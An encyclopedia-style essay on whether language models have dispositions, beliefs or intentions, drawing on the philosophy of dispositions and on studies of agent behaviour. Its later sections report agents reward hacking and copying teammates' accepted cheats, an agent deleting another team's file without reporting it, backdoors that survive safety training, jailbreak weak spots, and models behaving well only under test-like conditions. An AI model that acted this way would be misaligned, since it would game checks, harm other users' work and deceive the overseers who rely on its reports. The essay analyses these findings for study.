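# Whether a language model can have dispositions without beliefs or intentions

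## How a language model produces text, and what disposition, belief and intention mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each item in a fixed list of words and word parts is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such programs. Their output is regular enough for people to describe it in terms borrowed from human character. Users report that one model tends to flatter, another believes in a book that does not exist, and a third is trying to finish a job. These descriptions imply very different things about a model. Even a pane of glass can have a tendency to shatter, but normally only creatures with minds believe things or try to do them.

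Whether a language model can have dispositions without beliefs or intentions is a question in the philosophy of mind, though computer scientists, cognitive scientists and economists also debate it. The question also matters in practice. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that evaluators who define and measure deception in models already presume that the models have beliefs, since deception makes sense only relative to what the deceiver believes.

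### From text to scores

A model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of about 100,000 tokens, and splits the sentence "I like cats." into five tokens, "I", "like", "cat", "s" and the full stop. The model replaces each token of the input with a long list of numbers and passes these lists through the layers of a neural network, which is made of many simple, connected arithmetic units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Within the layers, an operation called attention mixes the numbers for each token with those for other tokens, in proportions that depend on the context. Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where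 attention adds information from "class" to the numbers for "it".

By the last layer, the list of numbers at the final position reflects the whole input. One more multiplication turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, including a negative one. No step so far involves chance, so the same weights and input give the same scores, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware.

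### From scores to probabilities

A formula with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a positive number, the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set.

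The same lecture notes give the example input "The capital of Germany is", for which "Berlin" should rank far above "Bonn", and "Bonn" above "Paris". This calculation uses invented scores of 5, 2 and 1 for the three words and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Berlin's share is 148.4 divided by 158.5, or about 0.94. At temperature 2, the formula first halves each score, which brings the shares closer together.

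| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 5 | 0.997 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Bonn | 2 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Paris | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

(Rounding keeps some columns from adding up to exactly 1.)

Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities in the table. A gap of 3, as between Berlin and Bonn, makes the higher-scoring token about 20 times as probable as the lower one at temperature 1, because exp(3) is about 20. At temperature 2 the gap shrinks to 1.5 and the ratio to about 4.5. Raising the temperature therefore evens out the probabilities and lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens, but the order of the tokens never changes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that every token keeps some positive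 probability at every temperature.

### From probabilities to text

To produce text, a sampling program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. With the figures above, a hundred runs at temperature 1 would give "Paris" about twice, and a hundred runs at temperature 2 would give it about ten times, even though the model's weights are the same. Once "Paris" is in the text, it is part of the input for every later token.

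Operators can also limit the role of chance. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes two settings that discard unlikely tokens before the draw. One keeps only the k most probable tokens, and the other keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen figure. Greedy decoding, the extreme case, always takes the most probable token, which removes the randomness but does not guarantee the most probable text overall. For example, it picks an opening token with probability 0.6 over one with probability 0.4. If the best continuation of the first has probability 0.3 and that of the second has 0.9, greedy decoding produces a pair with probability 0.18 and misses one with probability 0.36.

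That sum uses a general rule, which *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, states formally. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it. So a model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens. "Berlin", "It is Berlin" and "The German capital, Berlin" each have their own probability, although a speaker could use any of them to give the same answer. None of these probabilities is by itself the probability that Berlin is the capital.

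### What training changes

Developers start with weights that produce gibberish and adjust them in stages, rather than writing them by hand. Each stage affects the final probabilities.

In pre-training, the developers run the network over a collection of text, often trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. At each position the network computes its probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm compares them with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. If the right token is "Berlin", the error is about 0.06 if the network gave it a probability of 0.94, and about 3.9 if the network gave it 0.02. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the collection. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers,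 describes the error as how "surprised" the model is by the actual next token. "Surprised" is shorthand for a number here, and the field uses many similar shorthand terms, including "predict" and "learn".

The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or respond appropriately in conversation. Post-training adjusts the same weights further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train the base model on selected examples and also use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever produced high-reward outputs. The reward may come from human ratings of the responses or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. After post-training, a polite and relevant reply to a question is far more probable than before, and a refusal may be the most probable reply to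 a request for help with a weapon. Developers also train many current models to produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the same token-by-token loop generates before the answer.

A training objective explains how a model's weights came to be what they are, but it doesn't describe everything the trained network computes. Pre-training rewards only good next-token probabilities, and post-training selects for other things too. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from the pre-training objective that a finished model only predicts tokens. Their point leaves open whether anything else the model does is mental.

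A finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, though developers do release updated versions with altered weights. Differences between one reply and the next therefore come from the input, the sampling settings and chance.

### Prompts, conversations and agents

The input to the network at any moment is its context, which includes far more than the user's latest message. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) explains why, using the question of which country lies south of Rwanda. A question followed directly by its answer may be an unlikely piece of text when nothing marks a change of speaker, but plays and film scripts are full of named characters who ask questions and receive answers. A developer can therefore place hidden text before the user's question that introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent and gives a few sample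 questions with correct answers. The most probable continuation is then something such an agent would say.

Companies now do much of that work through post-training, but they still routinely use hidden opening text, usually called the system prompt, to supply instructions, background facts or a character for the model to keep up. A persona is such a character, with a manner that persists across a stretch of text. Changing the system prompt from a patient tutor to a sarcastic pirate makes very different replies probable, even though the weights stay the same.

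*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a conversation as two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop samples tokens until the reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. At each turn, the program gives the network the transcript so far. A chatbot can use your name in its tenth reply because your name is still in the network's input, or because the surrounding software saved it and put it back there.

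An agent is a language model running inside software that acts on the model's output. The software treats certain strings as commands, carries them out (by running a web search or a piece of code, for example), and adds the results to the context, and the model then continues generating text. The system can repeat this cycle for a long time with little human help. Some agents also keep files between sessions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes simulated characters in a virtual town, each with a written backstory and a growing "memory stream" of observations in plain English. The software selects relevant entries and feeds them to the model, which generates a plan for the day. The model's weights don't change, but the system as a whole retains information from one day to the next.

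The phrase "the model" is therefore ambiguous. Smolin and Wilder distinguish three things that could hold a belief: the base model, an instance of it with a particular text in its context, and the model while it adopts a particular persona. Shanahan would add the wider system, since on his account the network does nothing until someone embeds it in one.

### Disposition, belief, desire and intention

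A disposition is a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the example of a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck. Philosophers call the striking the stimulus condition and the shattering the manifestation. A glass that stands untouched in a cupboard for fifty years is fragile the whole time, because its fragility concerns what would happen if it were struck.

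People have dispositions too. Suppose Marta blushes easily. She has this trait even while she is asleep, and she would have it with nobody around to embarrass her. Embarrassment, a mental state, may well trigger the blushing. But the tendency to blush is not a view about anything, so it cannot be mistaken, and Marta does not blush in order to achieve something.

Suppose Marta believes that it will rain this afternoon. The encyclopedia article *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes belief as "the attitude we have when we regard something as true". A belief need not be solemn or conscious. Most people believe that they have a head, for example, but rarely think about it. Marta's belief has a content, the proposition that it will rain this afternoon, and she is wrong if it doesn't. Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state that takes a proposition as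 its object. Hoping that it will rain and fearing that it will are also propositional attitudes.

Desire belongs to the same class as belief, but unlike a belief, it is not defective when it fails to match the world. If Marta wants to stay dry and gets soaked, her desire goes unsatisfied, but she has made no error in having it. Action requires both belief and desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) observes that someone who believes it will rain will be disposed to take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and does not want to get wet. A person who enjoys getting soaked may hold the same belief about the weather and leave the umbrella at home.

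Finally, Marta intends to take her umbrella, which is more than wanting to take it. She could want to take it, also want to keep her hands free, and spend all morning weighing the two. When she intends to take it, she has settled the matter, at least until something changes, and she will look for the umbrella before she leaves. She also has a reason to take it, which her belief and her desire together supply. The entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three forms of intention, and Marta's morning includes all of them. At breakfast she intends to take the umbrella later, she picks it up with the further intention of staying dry, and she picks it up intentionally, which would not be true if she had mistaken it for her walking stick.

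The contrast between blushing and believing is less sharp than it first looks. If Marta dozes off after breakfast, she still believes it will rain that afternoon, just as she is still someone who blushes easily. Her belief also shows under the right conditions, in what she says, what she packs and what would surprise her. Mumford (1998), in the encyclopedia article *Dispositions*, gives belief as an example of a mental ascription with dispositional implications: someone who believes something is disposed to act in ways that suit the belief when the occasion arises. Few philosophers would deny that having a belief implies having such dispositions, but they disagree about whether having the dispositions implies having the belief.

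### Two questions

A model's outputs show statistical regularities, which are stable relations between kinds of input and the probabilities of what follows. A log of replies records only what the model has done. Someone who attributes a disposition to the model also makes a claim about how it would respond to prompts nobody has typed, and treats the pattern as a property the model has even when it isn't running. A sceptic can doubt that claim, or doubt that anything so dependent on chance, wording and sampling settings should be called a disposition.

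If they are dispositions, does having them imply having beliefs or intentions? Someone who accepts the dispositions but denies that anything mental follows from them thinks a model can be like Marta the blusher without being like Marta the forecaster. The answer may differ for belief and intention, since only intention requires a commitment to act.

There are four main views of what it means to say that a language model believes something. The most minimal is that a model's tendencies can be described without mental vocabulary, so "it thinks you wrote that paper" is at best shorthand for a longer statement about which strings its weights predispose it to emit. The other three are theories of belief in general, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini order by how much internal structure they require of a believer. According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to have a characteristic pattern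 of dispositions, so a model with the right pattern has the belief. Under interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict and make sense of its behaviour. According to representationalism, probably the majority view among philosophers of mind, a believer must have an inner state that carries the content of the belief and plays the right causal role in the believer's behaviour.

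## Whether a model's statistical regularities count as dispositions

The obvious way to explain what a disposition is uses an "if". To say that a chatbot is disposed to apologise when users complain is to say that it would apologise if a user complained. Philosophers call the general version the simple conditional analysis:

x is disposed to M in condition C if and only if x would M if C held.

M stands for the manifestation and C for the stimulus condition, in this case an apology and a complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis, and many others took it for granted. The analysis does not mention minds. As Mumford notes, even spin, charge and mass appear to be dispositional, so an account of dispositions has to work for electrons as well as for people.

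If the conditional analysis of dispositions were correct, language models would easily qualify as having them. With greedy decoding, a model gives practically the same reply to the same prompt every time, so very many conditionals of the form "given this prompt, the model would output that reply" are true. But most philosophers now think that such a conditional can be true when the disposition is absent and false when it is present. The counterexamples are called finks, masks and mimics, and each has a rough counterpart in how people run language models.

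### Finks

A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. This wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, even though it is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead at the moment of contact. That wire is disposed to conduct but would not conduct if a conductor touched it, because contact would remove the disposition.

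David Lewis responded by amending the analysis. Simplified, his version requires x to have some intrinsic property B (one it has regardless of its surroundings) such that, if C held and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M. For the live wire, B might be its free electrons. The wire has them now and would conduct if it kept them, so Lewis's version correctly classes it as live.

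A chat service could produce something similar if its software scanned incoming messages and sent those about weapons to a more cautious model. The original model might be strongly disposed to answer them, but no user would see it do so. The analogy is loose because the software swaps one model for another, whereas Martin's device alters the wire itself. Retraining a model as soon as testers report a fault is a closer match, because the test causes the same model's weights to change, although over days rather than instantly.

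Processing a prompt doesn't alter the weights, so they can't behave finkishly within a single conversation, which makes them a good candidate for Lewis's property B. But if the text of the conversation counts as part of the thing that has the disposition, every message changes that thing. Lewis notes in *Finkish Dispositions* that we can attribute a disposition to either party in an encounter, or to the system they form together, and that in a finkish case the encounter may alter the dispositions of one or both.

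### Masks

A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck it. Mark Johnston called things like the packing "masks". *Teleological Dispositions* retells Alexander Bird's example of a poison that is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but doesn't kill someone who takes the antidote in time. Unlike a fink, a mask leaves the disposition in place and interrupts the process that would have led to its manifestation. Lewis's amendment therefore doesn't help, because the glass keeps its molecular structure throughout and still doesn't break. In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser accepts this criticism and proposes a further modification to address it.

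The nearest thing to packing material for a language model is an instruction in its prompt. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and looked for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. This is also called reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or breaking the rules of the task. Instructions against cheating lowered the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the harshest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, eight models passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under the prompt than without it, which is the opposite of masking. These per-model results rest on few runs, since each model attempted each task only once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 audited runs.

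Adding a prohibition to a task arguably gives the model a different stimulus, rather than masking its tendency to produce the forbidden text. The network receives a system prompt through the same channel as the task and processes both together, whereas packing material comes between the blow and the glass. Masking is still a natural description, since the instruction leaves the weights unchanged and the tendency would show again without it. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple conditional analysis by claiming that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. Many people find this odd for glasses, but the parallel claim about prompts seems quite reasonable. A filter that deletes forbidden text after the network has generated it is a clearer case of masking, and very close to Bird's antidote.

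Safety training is harder to classify because it changes the weights. A model that once gave instructions for making weapons and now refuses may have lost the disposition to give them, or may still have it, masked by something inside the model. Choi argues that an object's own intrinsic properties cannot act as a fink. On his view, an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass is not fragile if it also has an intrinsic property that would remove that structure as soon as anyone struck it. Others, including Randolph Clarke and Lauren Ashwell, reject this view. If Choi is right and his view also covers internal masks, the refusing model has lost the disposition.

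Experiments on backdoors show why that answer may be too quick. A backdoor is a trained response that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived several kinds of later safety training, and training on hostile prompts could teach a model to hide the behaviour without removing it. Such a model would be disposed to misbehave when the trigger appears, but not in response to ordinary prompts. Saying only that training "removed the tendency" leaves out the condition under which the tendency remains.

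### Mimics

Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam, who detests the noise a styrofoam dish makes when struck. If anyone struck a dish within earshot, the Hater would come and tear it apart. The dish would therefore break if struck, even though it isn't fragile. Lewis's answer was that fragile things break by a direct and standard process, which doesn't include the Hater's intervention.

Suppose a user types "Reply only with the words: the Earth is flat", and the model does so. Lewis's requirement explains why this output should not be taken as a manifestation of a disposition to call the Earth flat when asked about its shape, even though it looks like one out of context. The model copied the words from the prompt, and a disposition to give that answer would have to appear in replies to questions about the Earth.

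This analogy is also imperfect. The Hater does the tearing, but the model's own network produces the sentence, so the model has a disposition to repeat what users tell it to repeat. The prompt makes that disposition look like a different one. An operator's program that replaces every reply with prewritten text would be closer to Lewis's case, because the same words would appear whatever the network generated.

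An agent that never cheats in evaluations may have no tendency to cheat, or it may lack the skill to do it. If it lacks the skill, its good record does not show that it tends to follow rules.

### Manifestations that are only probable

The analysis so far is in terms of what x *would* do, which is often too strong for a model that samples its tokens. In the worked example about Germany's capital, the model gave "Berlin" a probability of 0.94 at temperature 1. It would not output "Berlin" every time, but it clearly has a tendency to.

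Philosophers of science faced this problem earlier, with dice and radioactive atoms. In the 1950s Karl Popper proposed that some probabilities are propensities, or real physical tendencies to produce one result or another. He attributed them to a whole experimental arrangement, such as a die together with the way someone throws it. D. H. Mellor later attributed them to the object itself. On his account, a coin has a standing disposition that manifests, when someone tosses it, as a *chance* of heads rather than as heads. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson allow for probabilistic dispositions in a definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They define the causal basis of such a disposition as the property of the object that is enough, together with the stimulus, to give the manifestation the relevant chance of occurring.

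Either account can cover a language model. On Popper's account, the same weights at temperatures 1 and 2 form two arrangements, with propensities of 0.94 and 0.74 towards "Berlin". On Mellor's, the network has one standing disposition, the temperature is part of the stimulus, and the manifestation is the list of probabilities, whichever token the sampler then draws. Models are unusual in that anyone with access to the network's output can look up the probability of the next token, whereas physicists have to estimate an atom's chance of decay by counting decays. Nobody can look up the probability of something like cheating during an hour of work, because it could happen through too many token sequences to add up. Evaluators therefore run the agent repeatedly and count how often it cheats, although there are also more formal ways to measure propensities.

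The model tends to output "Berlin" even though, as a sceptic could point out, no real chance is involved. Computers normally draw tokens with a pseudo-random procedure, which produces the same draws whenever it begins from the same starting number. But about 94% of the possible starting numbers lead to "Berlin", and that proportion is as much a fact about the system as any single output.

### The proportion of cases

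If one suitable prompt is enough to show a disposition, a language model is disposed to produce almost any text, because a user who tries hard enough can find a prompt that makes almost any text likely. The model would be disposed to flatter and to insult, and to name Berlin, Bonn and Paris each as the capital of Germany, so calling it disposed to do something would be uninformative.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a scenario in which C holds and everything causally relevant to the outcome is specified. For a language model's sampled reply, this includes the entire input, the sampling settings and the random seed.

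Their account also covers what they call Achilles' heels. Suppose a solid concrete block has one weak spot, would break only if it landed on that spot, and happens to be hanging so that it would. The block would break if it fell, but it isn't fragile, because it would survive nearly every other fall. A jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training, exploits a similar weak spot. Suppose a model refuses 9,999 out of every 10,000 requests for bomb-making instructions and complies with the one that contains a particular string of nonsense. A safety team needs to know both that the model is not disposed to help people who ask for such instructions and that it is disposed to help when that string is present.

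Finks, masks and mimics also cause less trouble for this account, because most cases of striking a glass involve no packing and very few dishes have a Hater nearby. It also allows comparisons, since x is more disposed than y to M in C if x would M in a greater proportion of the cases. Barbara Vetter's related proposal drops the stimulus, so that a thing is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough share of all the relevant cases. That suits remarks such as "this model is a flatterer", which mention no trigger.

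The main difficulty is to say what the proportions are proportions of. There are infinitely many ways to strike a glass, and one infinite set of cases is usually no bigger than another. This part of the problem doesn't arise for language models, because their inputs are made of tokens from a fixed list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different inputs of 1,000 tokens is finite, at 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. But counting them all equally would be useless, because almost all of them are gibberish that nobody will ever type, so somebody has to decide how much each kind of input matters. A company thinking about its ordinary customers will weight inputs differently from one that expects determined attackers, and the two may reach different conclusions about the same model. Manley and Wasserman allow for this, since on their view the suitable proportion depends partly on the context in which someone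 makes the claim. The worry about being disposed to everything doesn't return, because no sensible weighting makes "Paris" a common answer to a plain question about Germany's capital.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of dispositions. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concludes that no conditional account handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily. But *Extended Intelligence* (2022) observes that a disposition may still imply that some conditional is true, even if philosophers cannot define dispositions in terms of conditionals. The lack of a definition does not stop glasses from being fragile, and it need not stop a language model from having dispositions.

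Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, leave open whether language models have robust dispositions to act, which they consider necessary for beliefs, desires and intentions. In terms of proportions, a disposition would be robust if it showed in most cases across a wide range of conditions. A model could have no robust dispositions and still have many narrower ones.

### What a log of past replies leaves out

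If an agent cheated in three of a hundred runs, the observed frequency is 3%, whatever happens later. Calling the agent *disposed* to cheat at about that rate is also a claim about runs that nobody has made, and it implies that something about the agent explains the figure. For a language model, that something is the weights together with the sampling rule, so a copy of both on another computer has the same dispositions before it produces any text. If the developer replaced one version with another during the logged runs, however, the average frequency may not match either version's disposition.

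Inferring a model's dispositions from a log of its behavior can go wrong in two ways. First, a disposition may fail to show up by chance. An agent with a 3% chance of cheating on each run gets through a hundred independent runs without cheating about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so a clean record of that length doesn't rule out a tendency of that size. Second, the choice of test conditions may hide a disposition, and more runs under the same conditions won't reveal it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that outputs under the conditions testers happen to sample don't uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. For example, a model that always follows the rules and a model that follows them only when its input resembles a test would produce identical logs in the laboratory.

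Public discussion often skips this step. Cawley (2026) claims in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that low-stakes cheating is a sign of worse to come when the stakes are higher. This may well be true, but that condition is untested, and the claim needs evidence that whatever produces the cheating in low-stakes tasks also operates in high-stakes ones.

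### Gray Swan's tracker

At the start of December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. For 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

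OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. These frequencies support the claim that, in conditions like these, Gemini 3.8 Flash is much more disposed to cheat than GPT-6.2 Astra, which is the kind of comparative claim about dispositions that Manley and Wasserman describe. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Smaller gaps are less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's or to the 8.0% of Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

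Very different dispositions can also produce the same average. A model that cheats in every run of one environment and never in the other 24 scores 4%, as does a model that cheats in 4% of the runs of every environment. The first has a strong tendency with a narrow trigger, which its developer might find and fix. The second has a weak tendency that could appear in any environment. To tell them apart, a reader needs the results for each environment, which Gray Swan also publishes.

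Whether the figures hold beyond the 25 scenarios depends on how well those scenarios represent the work people give to agents. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it less likely that a low score reflects familiarity with the test. But results can differ widely between tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of tasks. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, scored 14.1% on Gray Swan's test. These numbers don't conflict, because the models and tasks both differ, but neither is a Claude model's overall cheating rate. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats its own cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

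### Vaid's experiments on teams

Gray Swan compares models under one set of conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, mostly tested one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and varied the conditions. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that any correct solution would fail. Vaid prohibited the agents from writing code to suit particular tests, and told them to write ABORT and explain why if they could not complete the task. Agents working alone broke the prohibition 7% of the time.

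Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that contained the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, with a label of "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents with an accepted cheat in view, 94% cheated. The figure was 4% among those who could see only honest work. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file and used other models too:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
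|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% cheating rate in the first column is much higher than the 7% for agents on their own. One sentence in the instructions seems to account for most of the difference. When single agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even with no teammate's work to copy. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when given an empty file.

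The weights were fixed throughout, so the teammate's cheat did not give the model a new disposition in the way that retraining would. The model already had a weak tendency to cheat in one condition and a very strong one in another, and tests on isolated agents had triggered only the weak one. The effect of seeing a cheat did persist within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, against 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the earlier text remaining in the context.

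These results justify the claim that gpt-5.6-luna is strongly disposed to cheat on programming problems with a faulty test when its input contains a teammate's accepted cheat. They don't justify the same claim about AI agents in general, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs with an accepted cheat in view. Vaid points out that even which model cheats more may depend on the setting, since Hu and colleagues found in 2026 that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cheating also didn't always carry over from one problem to the next. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

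### One disposition or many

Someone could describe gpt-5.6-luna as having one disposition to cheat, with several triggers of different strengths, or as having a separate disposition for each kind of context. Philosophers call a disposition multi-track if it has more than one pair of stimulus and manifestation. An electron's charge is the standard example. The force on the electron varies with its distance from another charge, but physicists speak of a single property because one law covers all the pairs. A minority of philosophers, including E. J. Lowe, deny that any disposition is multi-track.

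The table gives some support to the single-disposition reading, since in all three models cheating rises with the number of accepted cheats in view. Other results point to two tendencies working together. A working cheat with no name or label attached raised cheating among single agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, which looks like a tendency to reuse code that works. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating even with no code to reuse, which looks like a tendency to produce whatever the instructions describe as acceptable. To decide between these readings, researchers would have to find out whether the same parts of the network produce the cheating in both cases. A list of cheating rates by condition would give the same predictions on either reading.

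The measurements of "cheating" don't depend on whether the model acted on purpose, although the word suggests it did. Vaid counted a submission as a cheat if it passed the faulty test with code that named specific test inputs, adjusted a value to satisfy a test against the rules, or modified the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest. Gray Swan's agent deleted a file that another team was using, and that is true whether or not the agent had any view about whose file it was. Vaid goes beyond the measurements in suggesting that the "accepted" label acts as permission. Agents often cited the label in their written reasoning, but Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label, because written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour. Those experiments compare rates of cheating under different labels, and the rates would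 be the same even if the permission explanation were wrong.

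## The view that a model's tendencies can be described without mental terms

Vaid's cheating rates would be the same whether or not any agent meant to cheat. On the most minimal view of models and belief, we can likewise describe everything a model does by saying what it is disposed to output, under which conditions and how strongly, without mentioning beliefs or intentions.

### What a prompt asks

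Suppose a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". In the 2022 paper, Shanahan argues that the user has really asked which words are most likely to follow that string, given the statistics of the vast public body of English text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. The same goes for a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, which the model continues with "the Shire", and for "Twinkle twinkle", which it continues with "little star". The network produces all three answers by the same operation, although to a reader they have very different relations to truth. The first is a fact about a real person, the second is a fact about an invented world, and the third is only the wording of a nursery rhyme.

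Shanahan is willing to grant that a model knows which words follow which, but denies that knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" amounts to knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For example, a person can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words don't state anything.

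The rhyme shows that the two kinds of knowledge are distinct, but a system could have both, as most adults do. To deny that a model has the second kind, Shanahan needs the further premise that something has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world. A man who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can check a map, ask a neighbour or lose an argument about it. A simple question-answering program can do none of these things. An encyclopedia also contains this fact, but we would say it "knows" the fact only figuratively.

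Post-training changes little on this account. Shanahan imagines a divisive politician, Boris Frump, whom a model with only pre-training is equally likely to praise or insult. After further training on human ratings, it calls Frump "a well-known politician". Its output can still be described as a prediction of which words are likely to come next, now limited to words that raters would approve of. This description fits less well when the reward comes from an automatic check on a mathematical answer. That training favours correct text, whether or not people often write it or like it, so the difference between true and false sentences affects the weights.

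Shanahan explained in 2024 that "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" was shorthand for a claim about how the word "belief" is used. The word is sometimes out of place for a model's output even where it would suit a person who produced the same sentence. He rejected some readers' interpretation of the 2022 paper as saying that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it is *just* a next-token predictor. For Shanahan, the word originally applies to situations in which someone finds something out and then acts differently. A person asked whether a nearby pot is full of water can go and look, but a text-only chatbot can't. The word needs fewer caveats for systems that take in images, fewer again for those that can fetch web pages or run code, and fewest for those that control a robot or an avatar.

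Many current agents meet this standard much better than the question-answering program of 2022 did. An agent that can list the files in a folder can check, in a limited way, what is there, and its next output depends on what it finds. Shanahan was still cautious about a robot whose language model had learned its words from text alone. But the argument for avoiding the word "belief" is strongest for the simplest systems, and it was never meant to show that a system built on a language model could not have beliefs.

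### Patterns that training selects

A model's text is grammatical, polite and on topic, and when text fits a pattern this closely, it usually suggests that somebody is trying to follow the pattern. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars considered the idea that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. This idea leads to a regress, because a learner must understand a rule before obeying it. Understanding the rule requires a language in which to state it, and that language has rules of its own.

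Sellars placed pattern-governed behaviour between obeying a rule and matching it by luck. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes a 1974 definition, on which such behaviour shows a pattern "because the propensity to emit behavior of the pattern has been selectively reinforced", and not because of an intention that it show the pattern. For example, the form of a honeybee's waggle dance indicates where food is. Bees perform the dance because natural selection favoured bees that did, and no bee has to plan its form. When parents correct a child's grammar, they may have the pattern in mind, but the child need not.

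The definition almost exactly describes reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced high-reward outputs. It also covers patterns that nobody wants. For example, if code that games a test earns reward, training makes the model more likely to write such code, even though the developers intended the opposite.

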